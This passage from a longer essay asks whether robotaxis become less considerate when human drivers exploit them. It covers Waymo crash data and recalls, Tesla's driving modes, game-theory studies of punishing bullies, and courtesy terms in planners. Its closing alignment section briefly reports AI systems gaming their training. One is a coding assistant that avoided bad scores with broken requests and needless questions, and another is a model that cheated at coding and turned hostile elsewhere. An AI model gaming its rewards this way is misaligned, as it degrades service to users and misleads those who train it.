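If the cars had become aggressive enough to put people in danger, the number of crashes should have gone up, but Waymo's figures suggest it didn't. In December 2025 the company reported 91% fewer crashes with a serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. On its Waymo Safety Impact page, with data to the end of June 2026, the reduction is 95% over 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The page also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

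These are running totals, so they mix the years of polite driving with the more assertive ones. But the fleet has grown so fast that probably more than half of the miles date from after June 2025, and a large rise in injuries would have shown up. A small rise in the worst crashes might not have, because the 95% figure implies about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and one or two more or fewer could easily be chance.

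The best independent check is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. However, the data end in 2024, which is too early to help, because drivers in San Francisco still regarded Waymos as the most polite cars in the city then.

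*Waymo Data Indicates Dramatic Safety Improvements Over Human Drivers*, a Pixel Envy blog post on the newspaper's story, suggests that Waymo's record was good because the cars were cautious and deferential, which would make assertive driving a step in the wrong direction. So far the totals give no sign that the change to assertive driving has caused deaths. But they can't refute the objection, because they don't compare cautious and assertive versions on the same streets. The assertive version might be safer than human drivers but less safe than a cautious version would have been.

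One detail in Waymo's figures supports Urmson's old worry. Nearly half of the injury crashes involving a Waymo are rear-end collisions, the category in which Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smallest, at 48%. The page does not show which vehicle was in front. If it was usually the Waymo, people may still be running into cars that brake too readily.

Crash rates measure danger, not the kindness that Deroy's claim was about. Crash databases don't record a pedestrian who hurries because a car has started to roll, or a driver who brakes to let a Waymo in. The cars could have become much less considerate while their safety record improved.

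### Tesla's menu of driving styles

Tesla's designers built several driving styles into its Full Self-Driving software, and the person in the car can choose among them from a menu, so a car can start driving more aggressively without having learned anything. In 2021 the choices were Chill, Average and Assertive. Tesla told owners that an Assertive car would follow other cars more closely, change lanes more often and perhaps roll through stop signs. In October 2025 the company added an even faster style called Mad Max.

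The rolling stops led to a recall in early 2022. People at Tesla had designed the software to let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour if it detected no pedestrians, cyclists or moving cars nearby. After meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, Tesla agreed to disable the feature in nearly 54,000 cars, which its staff did with a software update.

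To a bystander, Tesla's rolling stop would have looked the same as the one people report seeing a Waymo make. Tesla wrote a rule for it, with a speed limit and a list of conditions, while Waymo says it designs its cars to stop. If the reports are right, the behaviour was a product decision at Tesla and a fault at Waymo, and only the companies' internal records could show whether learning contributed to the fault.

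A menu also makes it less clear who the designer is. Tesla decides what Assertive means, and the owner decides whether the car will drive that way today. The cyclist beside it has no say in either decision, whereas Deroy's forecast depends on other road users changing the car by how they treat it. An owner who is tired of people cutting in can switch from Chill to Assertive. Exploitation has then made the car less kind, but through what the owner learned rather than anything the car learned.

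### California's freeway ban

In November 2026 a Waymo tried to drive past a traffic break that California Highway Patrol officers were running on Interstate 280, near San Francisco. This looked much ruder than a rolling start. In a traffic break, patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that someone can clear debris or an accident ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo went briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A day earlier, three Waymos had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame.

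On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets too. It still planned to test on highways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

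Two recalls followed on 19 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one covers cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving. The other covers junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which a Waymo followed an officer's directions and then briefly had its view of the officer blocked. Waymo had completed the update for the second problem by 6 November. It had no remedy for the first, so the cars are staying off freeways for now. Rivers gives the number of vehicles as 4,488 and reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo says none of these incidents caused a collision or an injury.

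The stated grounds for the ban concern construction zones and the police operation, and before Waymo can return, the state wants evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Those grounds do not support reading the traffic break as the next stage of the assertive turn, in which a car that has learned not to wait for other drivers won't wait for the police either. Hogan thinks that the software could not interpret the situation. A planner that doesn't recognise a traffic break may treat a weaving patrol car as just a slow vehicle with open road beside it, and passing a slow vehicle is something most drivers do without being considered aggressive.

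Waymo decided on an earlier recall in June 2026, after its cars had driven into freeway construction zones six times around Phoenix in April and seven cars had driven between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area in May. The filing, as quoted by The Washington Times (2026), gives the cause as "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", a failure to recognise the zone, or both. Neither cause has to do with how people had treated the cars. The first is a matter of weights, since the car treated some other danger as more important than staying out of the closed lane, and the second is a matter of perception.

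The episode does count against the designers' view in another way. Waymo had paused freeway trips in several cities in May to improve how its cars handled construction zones, and the state says the Burlingame incident happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective measures. Similarly, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymos that had stopped for a school bus started moving again while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software, but Claims Journal reports that most of the known violations came after the company said it had deployed the fix. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had failed.

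Designers decide what they want from a car, but they don't always get it. In both cases Waymo knew about the fault, had a strong reason to fix it and could check for it with a simple yes-or-no test. A slow loss of courtesy would be harder to catch before release, because it has no such test and few people would be looking for it.

### How exploitation could get through the gate

People who hold the first view can accept everything Waymo says about its loops and still reply that the gate stops unsafe versions but not inconsiderate ones, and that exploitation can still affect the car through the recordings.

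Suppose that the Critic flags every merge at which a car waits for more than 15 seconds. This might happen at 2 merges in 1,000 in a city where drivers let the car in, and at 50 in 1,000 in a city where drivers have discovered that it brakes for anyone. The second city then contributes flagged merges to the outer loop at 25 times the rate, and for many of them the better alternative will be to start earlier or leave a smaller gap. The retrained car does this, waits less and crashes no more often in the Simulator, and Waymo releases it. Nobody has decided to respond to exploitation, and perhaps nobody has even noticed it. If the new version is also less considerate elsewhere, that is drift, and it has passed the release gate even though everyone did their job.

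Whether this happens depends on what the Critic rewards. Waymo says the Critic assesses qualities such as safety, obedience to traffic law, smooth turns and comfortable braking. The last two mostly matter to the passenger. Waymo gives these only as examples, so the Critic may well also penalise a car for making a cyclist brake. If it does, and the penalty is large enough, the flagged merges will teach the car to find a considerate way out of the queue. Otherwise, all 50 merges will push it towards less considerate driving. Waymo also uses feedback from riders and from the communities where it operates, but these probably don't carry equal weight, because a passenger can complain about a long wait in the app, while a pedestrian who felt rushed has to find out where to complain.

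A change in Waymo's training data makes the reply more plausible than it would have been a few years ago. The company used to rely heavily on recordings of cars with people at the wheel, but it now has far more from cars driving themselves. It argues that nothing else can reproduce the situations and reactions a car meets when it is fully in charge. Those reactions include whatever people do because they know that no one is driving. Recordings of human drivers can teach a car their bad habits, but only the newer recordings can show it people taking advantage of a robot.

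Exploitation can also make cars more assertive through managers' decisions. When cars sit at junctions, trips take longer, passengers and the city complain, and eventually a product director asks the engineers for a more assertive car. Deroy's forecast has then come true for the fleet, and so has the claim that designers decide. It is still useful to distinguish a manager's request from pressure that arrives as a few thousand flagged merges, because they call for different remedies. Somebody can respond to the request by asking how the change will affect pedestrians, and the engineers can add a rule or a penalty to protect them. With the flagged merges, somebody has to notice the pattern before anyone can raise that question.

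Waymo's change seems to have come at least partly from managers, since Ludwick calls it necessary and Margines describes people working towards it. The public evidence doesn't show whether the flagged merges added to it. Outsiders don't know what the Critic penalises or by how much, or how often drivers took advantage of the cars before 2025. Waymo could find out by retraining the 2024 version on the road recordings made since, with its rewards and the Critic's standards unchanged. If the result drove more like the cars of 2026, the recordings would have made the cars pushier without anyone asking for it. If it still waved everyone through at a four-way stop, the change would have come from the people who changed the instructions.

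## The case that a machine can be firm and still benevolent

The third view is that a benevolent car has many options besides the two in the remark, becoming less kind or staying stuck. A car that lets everyone in could start taking its own turn while still giving other drivers theirs. It could also be tougher for a while with a driver who takes advantage of it, then go back to normal. Either way, exploitation wouldn't have to change the car's goals or how it treats people in general. The Waymo that honks at a swerving car but still brakes for it is a modest example of being firm without becoming less kind.

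Researchers have tried to make cars firm in two ways. One is to make the car's cooperation depend on how the other driver behaves. The other is to include concern for other drivers in the car's objective and let the car claim whatever that objective allows.

### Cooperation backed by a threat

In the Prisoner's Dilemma on the narrow road, a driver who pushes on today may suffer for it next time if the two drivers are likely to meet again. This is an example of the folk theorem, which got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s although nobody had published it. If two players are likely enough to keep meeting, they can sustain any arrangement that gives each of them more than the other could limit them to, because whoever breaks it can expect worse treatment from then on.

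A driver on the narrow road can always get at least 30 points by pushing on. Slowing for each other gives both drivers 70, so they can sustain it. They can also sustain an arrangement in which the human always slows and the car pushes on every second time, because the car then averages 85 points and the human 35, both still above 30. The theorem shows that a firm car can sustain fair cooperation even with selfish drivers, but it gives no reason to expect the fair arrangement rather than the lopsided one.

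The best-known way to make the threat is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at the first meeting and then doing whatever the other player did last time. Suppose the car plays tit-for-tat and a driver pushes on once before going back to slowing. The driver gains 30 points today (100 rather than 70) but loses 70 at the next meeting, when the car pushes on and the driver slows. After that, the car slows again. If d is the probability of a next meeting, pushing on loses the driver points on average when 70d is more than 30, or when d is above about 0.43.

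Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes. Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki (2011) describe two tit-for-tat players, one of whom misreads a friendly move as a hostile one. They then take turns retaliating until another mistake happens to break the cycle. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) calls such episodes "long and costly vendettas". On the narrow road, a pair caught in one would average 50 points each instead of a possible 70. According to Discover's *Forgiveness Math*, a few mistakes cut tit-for-tat's average score by 25%, making it no better than choosing at random.

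Generous tit-for-tat ends most feuds early by sometimes cooperating after a hostile move. Baek and colleagues give the probability of forgiving as 1 − cost/benefit, where the cost is what a player gives up by cooperating and the benefit is what the other player gains from it. On the narrow road, a driver who slows always gives up 30 points and the other driver always gains 70, so the probability is 1 − 30/70, or about 0.57. At that rate, a driver who pushes on gains 30 points but has a 43% chance of losing 70 next time, so pushing on gains nothing on average. If the car forgave more often, drivers would profit from pushing on. If both players forgive at this rate, one mistaken push leads to fewer than one further push on average.

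Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed in 1992 that generosity can win out, as Grim (1996) recounts in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*. In their simulation, every strategy made occasional mistakes, and high-scoring strategies became more common. Exploiting a cooperator earned 5 points, mutual cooperation 3, mutual defection 1, and being exploited 0. Relentless defectors took over at first. A small minority playing something very close to tit-for-tat then beat them, but later lost ground to a strategy that forgave a third of all defections. Forgiving more than a third would have made defection profitable, because a defection gains 2 points and retaliation takes away 3. When Grim put the strategies on a grid where each played only its neighbours, the most successful ones forgave about two thirds of defections.

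Sigmund told Discover that generous players could not have started this change by themselves, because strict retaliators were needed to end the defectors' dominance. If the same is true of traffic, a forgiving car may be too lenient to change drivers who are already used to exploiting robots.

However, success in these games is a poor guide to benevolence. Baek and colleagues also studied players who take their own last move into account. When a player who cooperates gives up less than about half of what the other player gains, as on the narrow road, the best simple rule for such players is to repeat a move that went well and change one that went badly. Suppose a car following this rule accidentally pushes against a driver who always gives way. The push goes well, so the car keeps pushing. A car that learned only from its points might therefore learn to cooperate with tough drivers and exploit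 timid ones.

### The one-lane bridge

People respond to a car that retaliates, at least in a computer game. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) recruited people in the US to drive a car across a one-lane bridge while a simulated self-driving car came from the other end. Each participant played 20 rounds. A round paid 13 cents, minus one cent for every two seconds the participant took to cross. The car that started nearer the bridge had the right of way, and this was the participant's car in half of the rounds.

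People bullied the car if they forced it to back off the bridge when it had the right of way and then finished first, or if they blocked it until the 26-second round ended. With the 18 people in the control group, the car always drove cautiously and backed off whenever someone took its turn. With the 37 people in the experimental group, it drove just as cautiously until someone bullied it. It then punished that person in the next round and went back to cooperating once they followed the rules.

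Cooper and colleagues wanted a punishment that was safe, which ruled out ramming, and that cost the car as little as possible. They used what they call a Stackelberg punishment, after a type of game in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses the best reply. Normally, the leader picks the strategy that earns it the most, given that reply. In a Stackelberg punishment, the leader still does as well as it can, but only among strategies that cap what the follower can earn:

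maximise V(car) subject to V(human) ≤ θ, when the human makes the best reply

Here V is what each side can expect to earn and θ is the cap. With the cap set at 2 cents, the software calculated that the car should drive onto the bridge, block it for 18 seconds and then finish crossing.

About 15% of participants never bullied the car, which left 16 bullies in the control group and 31 in the experimental group. All 16 in the control group did it more than once. In the experimental group, 14 of the 31 stopped after the first time, while the other 17 bullied the car again after at least one punishment. A difference this large between the groups would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0016). One person in the control group called the car "completely submissive". A person whom the car had punished wrote that any gain from barging "was quickly lost in the next round".

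The horn may explain part of the effect. In the experimental group, the car honked while a human was bullying it and throughout the round in which it punished them. The researchers say that without the horn, participants did not understand why the car was behaving as it did. From what participants wrote afterwards, the researchers think the punishment mattered more than the noise, but they did not test a car that honked and never punished. Honking alone might have shamed some people into stopping, which would let the car be firm without punishing anyone.

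The same calculations show that if the car had maximized only its own earnings, with no cap on the human's, its best strategy would always have been to bully. It would have crossed first in every round, whoever had the right of way, because the human's best reply to a car that always goes first is to wait. The car in the experiment was fair only because Cooper and colleagues had hard-coded its cooperative mode and the rule for leaving it. A car that learned the game from a reward for crossing quickly would probably have become a bully. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a car can be firm and fair, but it gives no reason to think that training a car to make progress would make it both.

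The punishment was also far larger than the offence. In the simplified game the software used for its calculations, the human earned about 12 cents if the car yielded and about 10 if it went first, so bullying gained roughly 2 cents. The punishment cost the bully 8 to 10 cents, and the car lost about 9 by spending 18 seconds on the bridge. A gentler car could have punished people by just going first in the next round. That would have cost a bully 2 cents if they were due to go first in that round and nothing otherwise, so it would not have deterred someone playing for the money.

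### Putting a price on other people's trouble

A car can also be firm without punishing anyone if its objective sets how much other people's trouble counts. Sun and colleagues gave a planner a courtesy term, so that it minimises

own cost + λ × max(0, other driver's cost − comparison cost)

The car's own cost includes delay, discomfort and danger, and λ sets the strength of the courtesy. The comparison cost is what the other driver's cost would have been in a reference situation. The planner isn't rewarded for making a driver better off than that, so it has no incentive to do favours. In simulation, a car with a higher λ left a larger gap when it merged ahead of a human, who then braked less. If the human was going faster, the courteous car slowed down and merged behind.

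Whether drivers can exploit such a car depends on the baseline it uses to measure the trouble it causes them. Sun and colleagues tried three baselines: the car is absent, the car does everything it can to help, or the car carries on as before. The choice mattered when a human wanted to turn right into the road ahead of a car that was going straight. If the baseline was an absent or perfectly helpful car, any delay to the human counted as the car's doing, so the car slowed and let the human go first. If the baseline was a car that carried on as before, going first counted as no extra trouble, so the car went first.

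A driver who likes to cut in can therefore take advantage of a car that uses either of the generous comparisons, because the car counts any delay to that driver as harm it has caused. Comparing with what would happen if the car carried on as before prevents this, but it also lets a car that is already barging in continue without counting any harm. None of the three comparisons takes the right of way into account. A firm car might do better to compare with how the other driver would have fared if both had followed the rules of the road.

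Human drivers seem to show courtesy of this kind. Sun and colleagues fitted two cost functions, one with the courtesy term and one without, to 100 real lane changes on a Californian motorway, then tested both on another 53. The one with the courtesy term predicted the drivers' behaviour much more accurately. The researchers warn against copying the human value of λ, because people's courtesy may not be what we want from a car. They also let the car be courteous to only one person at a time. In one simulation with a high λ, the car backed up to block another vehicle so that the driver it was being courteous to could get past. A benevolent car would have to consider both drivers.

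The push-or-wait example shows how far a courtesy term can protect people. The penalty for a failed push, c, is still 9, and the penalty for waiting is w. The car pushes when the probability that the other driver will yield is above (c − w) / (1 + c − k).

| Points subtracted for courtesy (k) | Drivers let the car in (w = 0.5) | Drivers exploit it (w = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 2 | never pushes | 0.75 |
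| 4 | never pushes | never pushes |

With w = 3, a courtesy term that subtracts 2 points from a successful push raises the threshold for pushing from 0.60 to 0.75. The car still gets through, but it no longer pushes when it estimates that a driver is only 60% to 75% likely to yield. In a town where drivers let it in, the same car would never push. But at k = 4, it never pushes even in the town where drivers exploit it, and it is stuck again.

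A designer could avoid this by making k depend on whose turn it is. The car might lose 0.5 points for making someone brake on its own turn, and 4 points on the other driver's turn. In the exploiting town, it would then claim its own turn from anyone more than 63% likely to yield, and would never take anyone else's. It would be equally firm with everybody, without having to remember or judge them. This would still fail if w were high enough. If the car lost 6 points for waiting, it would take another driver's turn whenever that driver was more than 50% likely to yield. A fixed rule against taking someone else's turn would therefore be safer than a large penalty.

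Courtesy can also mean going first instead of giving way. *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) defines courtesy as disturbing another driver's plans as little as possible. The paper simulated cars entering a roundabout, starting from positions recorded in real traffic. If the courteous car was behind or level with the other car, it braked to let it pass. If it was ahead, it sped up to get out of the way. The courteous car was safer and slightly quicker than a selfish one. It kept an average of 10.3 metres from the other car, compared with 8.7 metres, and the encounter took 4.4 seconds, compared with 4.6 seconds. The other car in these simulations was automated and knew exactly what the courteous car would do, so the result is little evidence of how the courteous car would fare with people who want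 to take advantage of it.

In a broader traffic simulation, *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles* also found that courteous vehicles could benefit themselves, particularly in heavy traffic. But in moderate and heavy traffic, egoistic vehicles kept traffic moving better than equally courteous altruistic ones, although they were less safe.

### Estimating who is selfish

Another way to avoid getting stuck is to work out which drivers will cooperate. Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how much weight a person gives to other people's rewards compared with their own. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express it as an angle φ and assume that each driver tries to maximise

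cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other driver's reward

At 0 degrees, a driver cares only about their own reward. At 45 degrees both rewards count equally, and at 90 degrees only the other driver's counts. At −45 degrees the driver is competitive and wants a higher reward than the other driver. The benevolent car on the narrow road slowed if it valued the other driver's points at more than 3/7 of its own, a threshold of about 23 degrees.

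Drivers can't tell the car their angle, so its software has to estimate it. It predicts the path that a driver with each possible angle would take and picks the angle whose path best matches what the driver is doing. Schwarting and colleagues tested this on 92 recorded merges on a US highway. Compared with a model in which drivers did not respond to each other, treating everyone as selfish but responsive reduced the prediction error by 5%, and estimating each driver's angle moment by moment reduced it by 25%. MIT News' announcement of the work, *Predicting people's driving personalities*, said the system was not yet robust enough for real roads.

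The car's own angle is a separate setting. If designers fix it at 45 degrees, meeting a hundred selfish drivers will change the car's predictions about them but not its own concern for others. This answers the forecast that exploitation makes a car less kind, but only if the designers keep the setting fixed. Schwarting and colleagues also suggest letting the user choose the angle, or making the car more competitive while it merges.

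*Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner, tested in simulation, that keeps a fixed objective but varies its driving style. The planner estimates hidden traits of other drivers, such as aggressiveness, and can become more timid or more aggressive as it drives. Its objective rewards completing the merge and penalises delay, unsafe gaps and making other drivers brake hard. The researchers added the penalty for unsafe gaps partly because the planner's model of traffic, trained only on recordings without crashes, made bad predictions close to a collision. A car that relied on such a model to decide how hard to push might not detect the danger in time.

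Estimating people's selfishness doesn't deter exploitation, and may even reward it. In one simulation by Schwarting and colleagues, a car waiting to turn left let two selfish drivers pass, then turned in front of an altruistic one, who slowed down for it. The car crossed safely without becoming less kind, but the selfish drivers lost nothing and the considerate one lost time. If people noticed this, they would have a reason to drive selfishly near such cars. Under tit-for-tat, the selfish drivers lose instead. A designer who wants a car that never gets stuck and never rewards bullying would have to combine the two approaches, perhaps by using the estimate to stay safe and the right of way to decide who goes first.

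### From one bridge to a city

In the bridge experiment, the same two players met 20 times in a row, but most encounters on a road are between strangers. On the narrow road, tit-for-tat deters a driver only if the chance of another meeting is above 43%. If another meeting is certain, the car can forgive up to 57% of pushes and still deter the driver. At a 60% chance it can forgive only 29%, and at 43% none. In a large city, the chance that a given car and driver will meet again is probably close to zero. Punishing the driver would then deter nobody, so a benevolent car would have no good reason to do it.

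A driver may rarely meet the same robotaxi twice but meet the same company's robotaxis every day. If those cars all run the same software, the fleet is in effect a single player that the driver meets repeatedly. The cars could share a list of number plates and yield less readily to drivers who had bullied one of them. But a private company would then be keeping a record of how people behave on the road, and the method would not work on pedestrians, because they have no number plates.

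The fleet does not need to remember individual drivers if drivers learn how its cars behave. When the cars consistently take their turn, drivers will come to expect it, just as San Francisco's drivers once learned that Waymos were the politest cars in the city. A single privately owned car would never have enough encounters to build such a reputation. A software update that makes the fleet's cars give way more often could undo it by teaching people to push again.

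Retaliation has a further problem when the car can't tell people apart. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018), in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, studied players who sometimes treat one partner according to what another has just done. They put one player who always defected among 24 tit-for-tat players on a grid. When these mix-ups happened half the time, cooperation died out everywhere. When the 24 forgave a third of defections, only the defector's neighbours suffered. But in a group of 16 in which everyone met everyone, the forgiving players did better than the defector only if mix-ups happened less than about 41% of the time.

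A car that gets tougher with the next driver because of what the last one did punishes the wrong person every time. In a city, where almost anyone can meet anyone, such cars could spread the effects of a few bullies to people who have never bullied a robot. A firm car should therefore either be sure who cheated it or treat everyone alike.

Even when the car punishes the right driver, it also affects others. Suppose five cars are waiting behind the bully on a real bridge, and five behind the self-driving car. Blocking the bridge for 18 seconds delays those ten drivers by three minutes in total, to punish someone who gained about four seconds (2 cents, at the experiment's rate). It also delays the car's own passenger. If the car counts everyone's time, the punishment is justified only if it prevents a good deal of later bullying. Refusing to give up its turn is much easier to justify, because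 that delays only the person who wanted to take it.

Misjudging people is also a serious risk. In one real merge that Schwarting and colleagues analysed, a driver looked selfish after two seconds and was not leaving enough room. By five seconds, the same driver had dropped back and let the other car in. A car that had decided on its response after two seconds would have punished a driver who was about to yield. The researchers also found, in a simulated merge, that their estimates were unreliable until the two cars began to interact strongly, so a car gets its best evidence about a driver when it has little time left to use it.

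What counts as rude also varies from place to place. Wang and colleagues estimated that drivers entering a roundabout with yield signs gave courtesy a weight of 31% at an American site and 14% at a German one. The figures come from only about 25 encounters at each site, so they may reflect differences between the two roundabouts more than between the two countries. Still, a car tuned to the American drivers might mistake ordinary driving at the German roundabout for bullying. If the car retaliated and drivers there retaliated in turn, the result would be the kind of feud that one misread move sets off between tit-for-tat players. With a single car, the feud would end when they drove apart, but with a fleet, an annoyed driver could continue it against the next robotaxi.

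### Would people accept a car that punishes?

In the bridge experiment, 85% of the experimental group, where the car could punish people, described its behaviour as fair, compared with 91% of the control group, where it never did. The difference was not statistically significant. Only 32% of the control group called their own driving fair, compared with 73% of the experimental group. So most people in the control group took advantage of the car while thinking it unfair to do so, which suggests that many would not resent a car that stopped them.

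But participants had only a few cents at stake, and the car was empty. Nobody asked for the views of drivers who would have been stuck behind it, or of a passenger who would have been late for work because the taxi had stopped on a bridge to punish another driver. Participants also knew from the horn why the car was blocking them. On a street at night, an 18-second horn would annoy far more people than the driver it was meant to inform. Without the horn, people couldn't tell a car that was punishing someone from one that had broken down.

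Some evidence suggests that people want self-driving cars to do more than protect their own passengers. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) asked a representative sample of Germans how these cars should position themselves in everyday traffic. People were willing to take some risk to benefit other road users. That favours a car with a courtesy term, and it would probably make a car that deliberately slows others down harder to sell. The survey did not ask about drivers who exploit a car's courtesy, and people may well be less generous towards them.

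Someone other than the car could also do the punishing. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* treats exploiting a self-driving car as a choice people make when they expect to gain more than they lose. It describes a virtual-reality experiment in which people deliver pizza through city traffic, designed to test whether bystanders, social norms or the threat of an official penalty affect that choice. Robotaxis already carry cameras, so a company could pass recordings of the worst cases to the police. A fine doesn't delay anyone else on the road, and the person fined can contest it. Many people would dislike being reported by a taxi, but the car would then only have to take its turn in traffic.

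## The case that learning from people can change an AI's whole character

On the fourth view, what an AI learns in traffic might also change how it behaves elsewhere. A system rewarded for being tough at one merge might become tougher with people in general, or stop giving their interests much weight in anything it does. This worry comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Its researchers are mostly thinking of language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, rather than cars.

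Most language models don't learn from people while in use. Companies usually rely on batch retraining, as Waymo does, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*. But the wait between versions can be short. Cursor trains its coding assistant on users' reactions and produces a new version every five hours, according to its *Real-time RL for Composer*.

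### Rewarding hostility by accident

Suppose a company trains a customer-service chatbot to close cases quickly. Customers who get curt answers tend to give up, which closes their cases sooner, so training makes curt answers more common. The chatbot becomes rude, even though nobody at the company wanted that.

Subramani, Arike and colleagues (2026), in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, compare this to how jobs change people. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulating others. Training on real users taught Cursor's assistant something similar on a small scale. It avoided bad scores by making broken requests to other software and asking users needless questions, which made its service worse, though not hostile.

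This would change the car's character only if training strengthened more than the particular act. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains how that could happen. Several patterns of computation can contribute to one action, and reinforcement learning strengthens whichever ones led to the reward. A car might close a gap partly because of a pattern specific to that ramp's layout, and partly because of a broader pattern of pushing whenever people seem likely to give way. If pushing earns reward 100 times at each of ten places, training strengthens the broad pattern 1,000 times and each local one only 100 times. The broad pattern also applies at an eleventh place, where the car hasn't yet learned a local one.

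The same essay gives a reason for doubt. If training covers only a few kinds of situation, a few narrow patterns may be enough to get all the reward, and training then does little to favour a broad one. Patterns can also be active only in certain contexts. One model, for example, cheated on coding tasks but behaved well in chat. A robotaxi fleet drives on a huge variety of streets, so it might well learn a broad pattern about traffic. But all its rewards come from driving, so it is much harder to see why it would learn one about people in general.

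### Becoming like the people it meets

An AI can also become hostile by imitating people, even when hostility doesn't benefit it. For example, a chatbot in an online game might train on the players' messages and pick up their insults along with their slang.

Recordings of rude drivers can make a self-driving car rude if its software learns to drive by imitating them, but not if the software only learns to predict what they will do. Engineers can use separate programs for predicting other drivers and for driving the car, whereas a language model uses the same network to predict people and to produce its own behavior. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a language model first learns to simulate a vast range of characters from the text it reads. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. The network represents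 the Assistant's traits in the same way as those of the people and fictional characters it has read about.

On this theory, each training example is evidence of what the Assistant is like, so training it to give a reply makes it more like a character who would give that reply. A model that learns to brush off polite customers may become more like a callous person, and so be callous about other things too. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* uses this theory to explain why a model that learned to cheat at coding became hostile elsewhere.

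But the same act can point to different characters. If a user has asked the model to play a rude shop assistant, a rude reply shows only that it follows instructions. Somebody who refuses to let a queue-jumper in isn't necessarily callous. If the theory is right, being firm with people who are obviously cheating should do little harm to an AI's character. The risk is greater if the training data leave out the provocation, because then the firm reply looks like rudeness.

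What people write about machines may also matter. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that text about AI in a model's training data shapes the model's disposition. A wave of articles about robots turning nasty could therefore make later language models slightly nastier, which could lead to more such articles.

### When people react to the machine

This is a feedback loop, in which a system's behaviour changes the people who supply its next training data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when such loops stabilise in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes what it was meant to predict. If a bank predicts that a borrower will struggle to repay, it may charge a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to struggle. Traffic predictions also change traffic when drivers act on them.

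Perdomo and colleagues study a company that keeps retraining its model:

1. The company releases a model with parameters θ. (In the bridge experiment, θ was a cap on earnings.)
2. People react to the model, and their reactions produce new data with a distribution D(θ).
3. The company finds the parameters that would have made the smallest average error, or loss, on those data.
4. It releases a model with these parameters, and people react again.

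As a formula, with ℓ for the loss and Z for the data, each round sets

θ(next) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), where Z comes from D(θ(now))

The loop has reached a stable point when retraining returns the parameters the model already has. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always gets there, and quickly, if

ε < γ / β

ε measures how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The loss must curve upwards as the parameters move away from their best values, and γ measures how steeply it does so. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance between the current parameters and the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks towards zero if εβ/γ is below 1.

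A simple traffic example works in much the same way. Let x be the percentage of contested merges at which the cars of a fleet push, and y the percentage at which human drivers push. Drivers react to the current version of the cars:

y = 20 + r × x

The company then retrains the cars on what the drivers did, and the next version has x = 0.8 × y. For each extra point of pushiness in the cars, drivers become r points pushier. The table starts from a car that never pushes and compares a calm town (r = 0.5) with a touchy one (r = 1.5). No percentage can go above 100.

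| Version | Calm town: cars | Calm town: drivers | Touchy town: cars | Touchy town: drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 16 | 28 | 16 | 44 |
| 3 | 22 | 31 | 35 | 73 |
| 4 | 25 | 32 | 58 | 100 |
| 5 | 26 | 33 | 80 | 100 |

In the calm town, the cars settle at about 27 and the drivers at about 33. In the touchy town, each round is worse than the last until the drivers push every time. The engineers did the same thing in both towns, but the product of the two reactions, 0.8 × r, is 0.4 in the calm town and 1.2 in the touchy one. The loop settles by itself only if this product is below 1.

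Retraining can settle on a bad outcome. In the calm town, the cars and the human drivers both end up pushier than they began, and further retraining will never undo it. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from the best one, which has the smallest loss once people's reactions to it are taken into account. The two can differ because retraining fits each version to the reactions the previous version caused, without accounting for the reactions the new one will cause.

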